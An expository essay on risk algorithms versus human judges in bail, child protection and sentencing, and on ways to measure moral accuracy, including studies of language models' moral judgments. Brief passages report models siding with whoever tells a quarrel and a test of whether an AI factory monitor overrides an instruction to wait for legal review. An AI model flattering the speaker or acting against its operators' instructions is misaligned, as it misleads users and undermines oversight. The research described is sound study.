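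The teams got these results without following the score. They investigated about 30% of calls whether or not they saw it, and seeing it did not make them more likely to visit families with high scores. But it did change which families they chose. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score. Teams with the score wrote more in their notes about who had custody and what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

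The trial therefore supports the use of algorithms but not of mechanical rules, because the teams kept their discretion and used the score as one more piece of information. The result could have occurred without the teams becoming more consistent.

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, partly because state law sometimes requires a visit whatever the score. For example, it requires one after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even though a child with no history could have a very low score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where the outcome was unknown, they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score still did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm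 together would outperform automation, but on harm to children, the evidence shows only that the combination would probably do about as well. The case is stronger on fairness, because the score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than teams without the score did.

### Scores and racial gaps

The Colorado trial also suggests that the score reduced racial disparities. Among children with below-average scores, teams without access to the score investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. Among teams with access, the gap disappeared. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

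Better evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. In 2016 it became the first county to give child protection workers an automated risk score. Its Family Screening Tool goes further than the Colorado one, because the highest scores trigger a recommendation to investigate, which supervisors can overrule. More than half of the county's calls involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared calls from before and after the tool was introduced. Before, calls about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls about White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals of children from their homes within three months by 1.7 points, or about half.

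Rittenhouse and colleagues found that individual workers also came to differ less from one another in how they treated Black and White families. This is the most direct sign in any of these studies that an algorithm reduced noise between people. It fits the tool's design, since the effects were concentrated among the high-scoring calls where the county had a default. The researchers also report fewer mistakes in both directions, for both races.

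The study has weaknesses that the Colorado trial avoids. It was not randomised, so another change in the county after 2016 could explain part of the result. A "mistake" here means leaving a family alone when the county later removed the child, or investigating a family when the county did not later remove the child, and the county's own workers play a large part in those removals. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also lead a research programme on such tools, and Vaithianathan's team built the Colorado tool. The findings on race nevertheless point the same way in both counties and count against the common prediction that scores trained on past records must widen racial gaps.

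### Arrests as a measure of crime

Critics object that these records measure what officials do as well as what defendants and parents do. Suppose 20 out of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime. Police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so they make 10 arrests in the first and 5 in the second. A program trained on arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, although both groups commit crimes at the same rate. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, accept that even a count of earlier convictions may reflect racial differences in policing and prosecution as much as differences in crime.

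They reply that a program has to be compared with the judges it would advise or replace. Judges see the same criminal records, and there is substantial evidence that their own predictions are racially biased. A biased algorithm could therefore still treat Black defendants better than judges do.

This reply is fair, but it doesn't fix the measurement. If researchers use arrests both to train the program and to grade it, the program scores well for jailing the people police watch most closely, whether or not those people commit more crimes. To compare it with judges, researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on the police. New York's missed court dates largely meet this condition, because the court records them itself. So do the Colorado hospital records, which are especially useful because the tool was trained to predict foster care, and that depends partly on the agency's own decisions.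 The objection is therefore much stronger against claims about rearrest than against the main results from New York and Colorado.

Missed court dates are recorded accurately, but someone who forgot the date or couldn't get time off work counts the same as someone who left the state. A judge might reasonably think that only the one who left should have been in jail.

### How much risk justifies jail

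A bail decision combines a forecast with a judgment about how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. The New York program was tested only on the forecast. Simple algebra shows how much the judgment matters.

Let p be the chance that a defendant will miss court if released. Count the harm of releasing someone who then misses court as 1, and the harm of jailing someone who would have come back as w. Releasing the defendant does an expected harm of p, and jailing him does an expected harm of w(1 − p). Jail is the better choice only when p is larger than w(1 − p), which means:

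**jail if p > w / (1 + w)**

A judge who thinks that a needless stay in jail is a quarter as bad as a missed court date should jail anyone whose risk of missing court is above 20%. If she thinks the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying that ratio to bail would put the threshold at about 91%, and very few defendants would go to jail. Judges with these different thresholds could disagree about most defendants even if they agreed on every forecast.

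The same weight, w, can decide whether a rule beats a judge. Suppose that in 100 cases a rule releases 10 people who miss court and needlessly jails 30, while a judge releases 14 who miss court and needlessly jails 20. The rule does less harm if a needless jailing counts for less than 0.4 of a missed court date (w < 0.4), and the judge does less if it counts for more. Ben-Michael and colleagues built such a weight into their method, which shows the values for which the evidence favours the judge, favours the score, or is inconclusive.

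Kleinberg and colleagues avoided choosing a weight by comparing the program with the judges at the same jailing rate. If the same number of people go to jail and fewer of those released miss court, the outcome is better whatever w is. The researchers also checked violent crime and racial disparities, because judges might care about more than the outcome the program predicted. But comparing at the same jailing rate still treats all defendants with the same risk as interchangeable, which judges may not do.

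### Young offenders in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending that those with low scores avoid prison or jail. Offenders who scored just low enough to get this recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to prison or jail to fewer than half of the people recommended for one. Overall, they locked up as many people as before, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

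Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young offenders. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young offenders tend to have high scores. If judges had followed the recommendations in every case, the chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points for offenders under 23, relative to older ones, and their sentences would have become 53% longer. The actual relative increases were about 4 points and 12%.

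By the standard of prediction, the judges made a large and systematic mistake, because they kept releasing people who were especially likely to reoffend. But they probably understood the risk, since they could see the score and departed from it by being lenient to young defendants. Courts have long favoured such leniency, because many people think that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame for a crime than a forty-year-old. In the published version of the article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

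The smaller increase that did occur is harder to interpret. Judges may have underestimated how often young people reoffend, in which case the score partly corrected that error and left their intentional leniency in place. Or they may have deferred to the score against their better judgment. Researchers can't tell from sentencing records which explanation is right, but they could ask judges to estimate the risk before showing them the score.

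Stevenson and Doleac conclude that if judges are reluctant to jail young people before trial as well, studies like the one in New York may have counted some of the judges' mercy as error and exaggerated the potential gains from an algorithm. The argument is weaker for bail than for sentencing, because bail isn't a punishment and blame shouldn't matter. But a judge might think a month in jail does more damage to a teenager than to an older man.

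The Virginia score may have achieved little for other reasons too. Even the best forecasts Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, and it is unclear how much judges learned from the score.

Not all departures from the score express values that judges would defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Some judges also told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who wouldn't have. Albright (2024) found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 50% in borderline cases, apparently because judges could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. A judge who jails people to protect her own reputation is acting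 on a value that the score rightly leaves out.

### When better prediction is better judgment

A better forecast improves a moral decision when the person deciding already wants what the forecast helps to achieve. If a judge means to jail only defendants who are likely to flee, but jails the wrong people, a program that finds the right ones would improve her decisions by her own standards. Some judges do seem to make such errors. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He looks for decisions that no consistent weighing of jail against misconduct could explain. He has to assume that some facts about a defendant affect only how risky the defendant is, and not how much a judge minds jailing him, so he can't rule out that unmeasured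 values explain some of the decisions. Still, his estimate is better evidence of real error than a count of high-risk people released.

The estimate is a minimum, so the other 80% may make such errors too. But it suggests only that judges make some forecasting errors they would want to correct, and that algorithms can correct them. This is a narrower claim than the New York simulation might seem to support. The size of the gain for any particular judge depends on her other goals.

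Whoever designs the algorithm also has to make moral choices, often in decisions that look technical. *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the Allegheny tool, examines how such design choices can work as policy decisions. For example, the threshold for recommending an investigation determines how many innocent families will get a visit for each child the county protects. Less obviously, the screen in Colorado gave most prominence to the highest score among the children in a household. A family with five children has more chances to produce a high score than a family with one, so this choice may make large families look riskier.

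Some people reject the use of forecasts altogether. New York State's bail reform, which took effect in January 2020, released most people arrested for nonviolent crimes without bail, whatever their predicted risk. Yale Scientific cites a projection that the law could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 43%, about as much as the 41.9% in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation. The simulated algorithm chose whom to release so that crime wouldn't rise, which the law didn't guarantee. Julia Dressel, a computer scientist who has studied risk scores, told the magazine that she approved of the reform. Her reason, which would apply however accurate the algorithm was, was that nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial because of their risk.

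## Measuring moral accuracy without an agreed right answer

Data on missed court dates can't show whether Dressel is right that it is wrong to jail people before trial for the risk they pose. Most questions about what someone deserves can't be answered with outcome data either. Measuring moral accuracy, meaning how close verdicts come to the right ones, therefore requires indirect evidence.

### What repeated answers can prove

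Suppose a surgeon chooses patient A over patient B on Monday, then B over A on Wednesday, given the same facts. If one of the patients had the better claim, she was wrong once. We can tell this without knowing which patient had the better claim, so how often people contradict themselves limits how often they can be right.

To find the limit, suppose a yes-or-no question has one right answer, and a person gives it with probability p each time, whatever she said before. Two of her answers agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The probability of agreement, a, is therefore:

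**a = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p + 2p²**

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 = 1 − 4p + 4p², which is the same as (2p − 1)². Taking the square root and solving for p gives two possible values:

**p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2  or  p = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2**

If a person's two answers agree 82% of the time (a = 0.82), 2a − 1 is 0.64 and its square root is 0.8, so p, the probability that she is right, is either 90% or 10%. We can't tell which from her agreement with herself, but her accuracy can't be higher than 90%.

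When some questions are harder than others, people will usually fall short of the maximum accuracy the formula gives. Someone who answers 64% of the questions the same way every time and tosses a coin for the rest will also agree with herself 82% of the time, but her accuracy will be only 82% even if all her consistent answers are right.

The derivation assumes the two answers are independent. A person who remembers her first answer and repeats it will agree with herself more often, which raises the limit and hides some of her mistakes. But a slightly looser limit doesn't require independence. When two answers disagree, exactly one is right, so even if every matching pair is right, average accuracy can't exceed a + (1 − a)/2, or (1 + a)/2. With 82% agreement, the limit is 91%.

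The looser limit also applies to two different people. If the two judges in the Miami immigration court received similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of every 100 Colombian applicants. Even if every claim had a right answer and both judges reached it in all of the other 17 cases, their decisions would have been right at most 58.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. We can calculate this without knowing whether any applicant deserved asylum. Members of the public changed their answers to the divisive kidney choices about 20% of the time, which limits their accuracy on those choices to about 89%.

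However, perfect consistency does not show that judgments are accurate. An official who refuses every asylum claim never contradicts himself, so the ceiling on his accuracy is 100%, but he is wrong about everyone who deserves asylum. Any mechanical rule, however bad, has the same ceiling.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a small language model that became more consistent with training but less accurate at interpreting fables. The researchers trained it to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated as better. Training reduced the share of ambiguous dilemmas on which the model changed its verdict when the options were reversed from 14.3% to 6.6%. This raised the highest accuracy it could have achieved on those dilemmas from about 93% to 97%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable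 from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Interpreting fables is partly a reading test, so this is weak evidence that the model's moral judgment got worse, but there was no sign that greater consistency had improved it.

### Changing facts that should not matter

If a judge adds six months every time the defendant is unemployed, asking her the same question twice won't reveal the bias. Researchers could detect it by giving her two files that differ only in whether the defendant has a job. If everyone agrees that employment shouldn't affect the sentence, at least one of her two sentences must be wrong. This tests invariance, meaning that a verdict stays the same when only irrelevant facts change. The test can detect some stable biases as well as noise, and the looser limit applies to it too. If a yes-or-no verdict changes in 30% of such pairs, at least 15% of the verdicts are wrong.

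Researchers can change a morally irrelevant fact, such as the order of the options or the defendant's race, and check whether the judgment changes. They can also ask whether someone should keep a promise, then whether they should break it, and check that the two answers are consistent. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models had a systematic yes–no bias that people did not share.

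An invariance test needs a moral premise because, as Chang pointed out, someone has to decide which facts are irrelevant. But that premise is much weaker than a full set of right answers. People who disagree about how long a burglar should spend in prison can still agree that his religion shouldn't affect the sentence. The test can't settle disagreements about which facts are relevant. Many people in the kidney surveys wanted age to count, so a rule that favours the young fails the test only if one already thinks age shouldn't count.

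Changing a detail in a case can also convey more information than the researcher intended. Unemployment may have nothing to do with what a burglar deserves, but it may help a bail judge predict the risk that he won't return to court. A judge who treats two files differently because only one defendant is unemployed may be responding to a real difference in that risk. Paraphrases can also convey unintended information, as in the dispute over "200 people will be saved".

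An official who refuses every asylum claim, whatever the facts, would pass a test that changes only irrelevant details, such as the applicant's name or the order of the paperwork. A fair test must therefore also change facts that everyone considers relevant, such as whether the applicant has been tortured, and check that the verdict changes.

### Comparing verdicts with a reference group

Most researchers who study the moral judgment of language models use the more direct method of comparing the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or of people recruited online. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that 75% did this. Only 41% checked whether the verdicts were consistent, and 15% checked whether they fell within a range that reasonable people could accept.

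Agreement with a group measures accuracy only if the group is right, and the choice of group can determine how accurate a system appears. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give advice on medical dilemmas from the judgments of a professional ethicist. It needed a single correct answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Training on a different ethicist's judgments might have produced a different program, and each program would have scored well against the ethicist it learned from.

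Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting what a population will say about a moral question from deriving an answer from a moral theory. A model can do either without the other. If most people in a country approve of flogging thieves, a model that predicts their answers perfectly will judge flogging acceptable, and a model that correctly applies a theory under which flogging is wrong will score poorly at predicting those answers.

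Other researchers show people a piece of moral advice and ask how good it is. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, above those written by people when they didn't know which was which. The human explanations came from university undergraduates, so they were easy to beat.

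In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from a stronger human opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, which reported on an early version of the study, 900 raters recruited online found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". The difference seems to have been slight, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that such findings should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so hard. A researcher quoted by PsyPost made the more basic objection that high ratings don't show that the advice is sound.

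Raters may be responding to the prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes this argument. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers tried to remove the problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They then asked which advice was more useful, which is a reasonable question about an advice column, but useful advice can still be wrong.

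### A moral Turing test

Beliefs about who wrote the advice may also influence raters. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older models in the GPT-3.5 family. Some were ordinary practical questions, and others were dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. New participants read each verdict with its justification, guessed whether a person or a machine had written it, and said whether they agreed. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

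Participants correctly guessed whether an answer came from a human or a machine 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. In dilemmas like the footbridge, they agreed more with the machines' answers than with people's, although this was clear only for the newer model. On questions with no moral stakes, they preferred the human answers. In every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whatever the true source. So people could prefer a machine's moral answers while believing that the answers they liked came from humans.

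Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But the participants chose the labels themselves, so they may have concluded that a machine wrote an answer because they already thought it was cold or foolish. Assigning the labels at random could separate the two explanations. In either case, people can agree more or less with the same text for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

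The researchers also had a model rewrite the older machine's answers to shorten them and add typos. Participants found these versions harder to identify as machine-written, and they no longer preferred the machine's answers in footbridge-type dilemmas. A test of moral accuracy shouldn't depend on spelling and length, though the rewriting may also have removed some of the reasoning.

Even without these distortions, approval would measure accuracy only as well as the raters could recognise a right answer. People can often check a mathematical proof they couldn't have found, but a rater usually checks moral advice against her own opinion, so advice that corrects a common prejudice will tend to score worse than advice that repeats it. Approval and accuracy sometimes clearly conflict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their model on stories of everyday quarrels, told from each side in turn.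 Before training, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 45% of cases, and training hardly changed this. Both parties to a quarrel might approve of such advice, but if only one of them was in the right, the advice misled the other.

### Estimating a hidden truth from many raters

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how accurate each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority view on each question. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error, revises the answers by giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

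A simple version with three raters shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, each rater has a fixed accuracy, and they make their mistakes independently of one another. By the same algebra as before, the rate at which raters 1 and 2 agree satisfies 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and the other two pairs have matching equations. Combining all three gives:

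**(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)**

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. Rater 1's accuracy is then 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. As before, the equations have a second solution, in which the raters are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To rule it out, we have to assume that the raters are better than chance.

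The method fails when raters share an error. Suppose a shared prejudice leads these three raters to the same wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, and they perform as before on the rest. Their real accuracies fall to 72%, 64% and 56%. But each pair now agrees more often, in 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6% of cases, so the formula gives accuracies of about 91%, 85% and 78%, all higher than its estimates without the prejudice.

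It is plausible that several doctors misread a scan independently, but independence is much less plausible for moral judgments, because people who grew up in the same society tend to have the same blind spots. A lone opponent of slavery rated alongside ten slaveholders would get a very low accuracy score, and the method would give her opinion almost no weight. Adding more raters from the same society wouldn't help. Adding raters from very different societies might, but they could disagree because they hold different principles, and the method would then treat one group's principles as the truth and the other's as error.

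Pooling judgments can even produce a view that matches none of them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five language models to choose the worse of two wrongs, such as an act of cruelty and an act of disloyalty, in twelve sets of comparisons. Averaging each model's answers over all twelve sets produced a tidy ranking of moral values for four of the models. For three of those four, the ranking didn't match the model's choices in any individual set.

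### Grading the reasoning

All these methods assess only verdicts, but a person can reach the right verdict by luck or imitation. In *Discerning What Matters* (2026, first released in 2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compare this with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. They therefore grade five parts of moral reasoning: identifying the features that matter, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall verdict, and noticing what further information would help.

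In their first experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public answered questions on these five points about twelve short moral stories from earlier research. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each point. Four of the models did significantly better than the public at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five points. The advantage was modest even for GPT-4o, which had the largest lead on identifying features. Based on the fitted scores, raters would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

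These vignettes may have been in the models' training data, and their writers had already left out most irrelevant details. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared twelve new stories from unpublished narratives. They removed morally loaded words and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and two did worse at weighing it. Raters would prefer the answer of the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only about 41% of the time. The models and the public did about equally well at explaining reasons and reaching a verdict.

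An official deciding a real case has to find the relevant facts in a thick file, so the second experiment is closer to the work an algorithm would take over. But its stories were both new and cluttered, so we can't tell which change hurt the models. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers for each story, which makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

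The second experiment included professional philosophers, who scored no better than the public on any of the points. Philosophers may be no better at everyday moral problems, or they may be better in ways that raters without philosophical training couldn't recognize. We can't tell which from this study because the graders were members of the public, so the scores are still a form of approval, although for separate parts of an answer.

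Scoring answers against written criteria relies less on a rater's overall impression. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had philosophers write more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 cases. An AI grader checks which criteria each answer meets, such as identifying everyone affected. The best models did surprisingly poorly, but Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this was partly because of the test. They point out that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote those lists, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points.

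The models also did the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers listed, compared with 68% to 72% when they simply discussed the cases. This shows that the models can identify more of the relevant considerations than they mention in their ordinary answers. But a very small model covered 81%, which suggests that listing considerations is easy. A judge could list every relevant fact about a burglar and still weigh them badly, sending him to prison for far too long. Weighing is harder to grade than listing, because the grader needs a view about the right weights.

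In a 2026 *Nature* paper, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities conclude that existing tests do not prove moral competence, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham. They want evidence of how and why a model reaches its answers. A model's written explanation is only partial evidence, because it may be a plausible account of a verdict the model reached in some other way.

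### Looking for verdicts that cannot all be right

Some of the newest proposals test whether verdicts are consistent with each other, which requires no reference answers. Wasson and colleagues look for cycles in which no ranking fits all the judgments. Suppose an AI military adviser has to choose between three targets. Striking the first would expose civilians to a horrifying sight, striking the second would damage an ally's tanks, and striking the third would destroy a religious site. If the adviser judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, its judgments form a cycle. At least one of them must be wrong if "worse than" is transitive, as most philosophers believe, though a few, such as Larry Temkin, disagree. The absence of cycles is not evidence of accuracy, because reversing a correct ranking would make it wrong without creating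 a cycle.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) looks for contradictions in models' answers. The researchers ask a model three moral questions about each scenario, translate its answers into formal logic with the help of AI and human annotators, and check each pair of answers for inconsistency. This method can find conflicts that comparing verdicts would miss, but a careless translation could create a contradiction that wasn't in the original answers.

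Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, combine several tests. In one of their three scenarios, an AI system that monitors a factory detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review before acting. They rewrite each scenario in five ways, raise the stakes in five steps, run every version many times, and score four properties:

- **Stability** is high if rewording the scenario hardly changes how often the model acts.
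- **Monotonicity** is high if raising the stakes moves the model in one direction. If it acts in 10%, 30%, 20%, 60% and 90% of runs as the leak gets worse, it moves by 100 points in all but ends up only 80 points from where it began, so it scores about 0.8.
- **Decisiveness** is high if the model nearly always acts or nearly always waits. If it acts in a share p of runs, the score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), so a model that acts half the time scores 0.
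- **Pareto viability** is high if the model picks the option that everyone affected prefers and every relevant authority permits, in versions of the scenario where there is one.

The decisiveness score equals 2a − 1, the quantity under the square root in the reliability ceiling. A model that acts in 90% of runs scores 0.64, which again limits its accuracy to 90%. The other scores add information that repeating a question can't provide. For example, a model that intervenes in small leaks and ignores large ones could be perfectly decisive at every level and still score low on Pareto viability when everyone wants it to stop a large leak.

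None of the nine models that Libert and colleagues tested met all four conditions in every scenario. In one scenario, a customer asks a financial company how it uses personal data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details, while Kimi K2.6 withheld them 85% to 90% of the time, as the company preferred. The two models still earned nearly the same overall score in that scenario. The researchers intended this because they wanted a minimum standard that any moral outlook could accept, but it means the scores can't show which policy is better.

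Pareto viability is the exception, because it checks judgments against cases where nobody objects to the answer. Courts could test a sentencing rule this way by checking that it never imposes twenty years in prison for stealing a sandwich. A rule that fails such cases is bad, but passing them is less informative because people dispute the cases that matter most.

Libert and colleagues also warn against training models to score well on their tests, because the easiest way to do so may be to follow a rigid rule. A judge who revises her view when she learns something new could appear less stable than one who ignores new information.

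### If there are no moral facts

So far the argument has mostly assumed that moral questions have right answers. Moral realists think they do, independently of what anyone believes. Others deny this and think moral judgments express attitudes or depend on the standards of a person or society. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible, which depends partly on which side is right.

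A person who denies moral facts can still apply the reliability ceiling to one judge at a time. If a surgeon's own values favour patient A, choosing patient B is a mistake by those values, and her contradictions limit how often her choices can match her values. But the ceiling doesn't apply across people unless they share a standard of rightness. On the divisive kidney choices, two people chosen at random disagreed 40% to 50% of the time. If moral facts exist, a typical person's accuracy is at most about 72% on the choices with 40% disagreement and 50% on those with 50% disagreement. If rightness depends on each person's values, both people may have made no mistake. That defence is weaker for the Miami judges, because both had sworn to apply the same asylum law.

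Invariance tests also measure a judge against her own standard. A judge who says that race is irrelevant but sentences Black defendants more harshly fails, whatever the truth about moral facts. A judge who believes that race should count, and consistently applies that belief, passes. A moral realist can say that she is mistaken. Someone who denies moral facts can condemn her and try to have her removed, but can't say that she has missed an independent truth.

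The dispute matters most for how we interpret approval. To a realist, a crowd's approval is evidence only if the crowd tends to be right. Someone who thinks morality is whatever a community would endorse could treat the community's approval as close to moral correctness itself. Even then, the judgments that count are presumably those people would endorse if they knew the facts and weren't misled by prose style or guesses about the author, which is why Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct for ignorance and bias. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate a community's underlying consensus, including any prejudice that everyone shared.

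Grading the reasoning behind a moral judgment is useful whether or not moral facts exist. Realists and people who deny moral facts can both criticise an answer that makes a factual error, contradicts itself or overlooks someone who would be hurt, provided the person answering cares about such people. They disagree about grading how much weight the answer gives each consideration. A realist thinks one set of weights may be correct even if no philosopher has found it. Someone who denies moral facts thinks a grader who marks an answer down for its weights is enforcing her own values or those of her society.

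### Errors that show without an answer key

Without an agreed right answer, we can detect an error only when a verdict conflicts with something else that people accept. This happens when a judge decides the same case differently on different occasions (occasion noise), responds to facts that all sides call irrelevant, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, gives contradictory verdicts, or makes a choice that everyone affected would reject. People who think there is a single right verdict can also count disagreement between judges as a sign of error. Usually the conflict shows that at least one verdict is wrong but not which one.

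An error that affects every verdict in the same way doesn't make the verdicts inconsistent with each other. A judge who gives every offender twice the sentence he deserves can still be stable, ignore irrelevant facts, rank the crimes correctly and respond to their seriousness. The same is true of a bail rule that sets the threshold for jail too low, or a kidney allocation rule that gives age too much weight because nearly everyone does. So these methods can detect some biases but can't measure total bias.

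Consistency checks can prove that judges make many mistakes, as in Miami, but they can't prove that a rule makes fewer. A rule avoids most conflicting decisions simply by applying the same criteria to every case, even if those criteria are wrong.

Measuring a judge's consistency cannot show whether making her more consistent would make her more accurate. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict in eight cases out of ten, and a 30% chance in the other two. She is right 62% of the time. A model that always gave her more frequent verdict in each case would be right 80% of the time. Suppose a second judge has a 30% chance in eight cases and a 70% chance in two. She is right 38% of the time, and a model of her would be right only 20% of the time. If asked about the same case twice, each judge would give the same verdict 58% of the time, so a court could not use repeated questions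 to learn which judge to automate.

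## Unusual cases and the power to make exceptions

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the case for formulas over experts, also gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the professor's doctor tells the sociologist that the professor has just broken his leg. The sociologist should ignore the equation, because it has no term for broken legs.

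Meehl did not think this gave experts much freedom to override a formula. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he, Dawes and the psychologist David Faust warned that experts who have that freedom see too many exceptions, and spoil more of the formula's predictions than they correct. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on an evening out is nearly certain. A parole officer who senses that a prisoner has sincerely changed cannot easily verify the change or be nearly certain of its effect on whether the prisoner reoffends.

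In moral decisions, a fact the algorithm leaves out may change what someone deserves as well as what he is likely to do. A sentencing table that adds two years for using a knife will add them even for a woman who grabbed a bread knife while her husband was strangling her. Most judges would notice that she was defending herself. But a judge may also make an exception for a polite defendant who reminds her of her nephew, and be just as sure that his case is special.

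The psychologist Gordon Allport thought formulas had a more basic flaw. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport may be right that something in the boy's life makes him certain not to reoffend, but this helps officials only if they can tell which boys are like that. If they can't, they will make the fewest mistakes by relying on the rate.

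### Fewer mistakes, all in the unusual cases

Suppose a noisy judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. She has an 80% chance of being right in each ordinary case, but only a 30% chance in each unusual one, because she often overlooks the decisive fact. A rule that gives whichever verdict she would reach most often in each case will be right in every ordinary case and wrong in every unusual one.

If 20 cases in every 100 are unusual, the judge correctly decides 64 of the 80 ordinary cases and 6 of the 20 unusual ones, or 70 in all. The rule correctly decides all 80 ordinary cases and none of the unusual ones. Replacing the judge with the rule therefore lowers the chance of a wrong verdict from 20% to zero in ordinary cases, but raises it from 70% to 100% in unusual ones.

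How common would unusual cases have to be for the judge to catch up? Let u be their share of all cases, p the judge's accuracy in ordinary cases and q her accuracy in unusual ones. The rule's accuracy is 1 − u, and the judge's is p(1 − u) + qu. The two are equal when:

**u = (1 − p) / (1 − p + q)**

For this judge, that is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, at which point she and the rule are each right 60% of the time. Unusual cases are unlikely to be that common, so the rule looks like a fairly safe choice over this judge. The break-even share depends heavily on the judge, however. One who is right in 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones ties with the rule when about 7.7% of cases are unusual, and beats it when more are.

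Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally bad. The first judge makes 16 mistakes in ordinary cases and 14 in unusual ones, while the rule makes 20, all in unusual ones. If a mistake in an unusual case does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a mistake in an ordinary one, the rule does more harm despite making fewer mistakes. A difference that large is possible in sentencing, where the unusual defendant may be someone like the woman with the bread knife.

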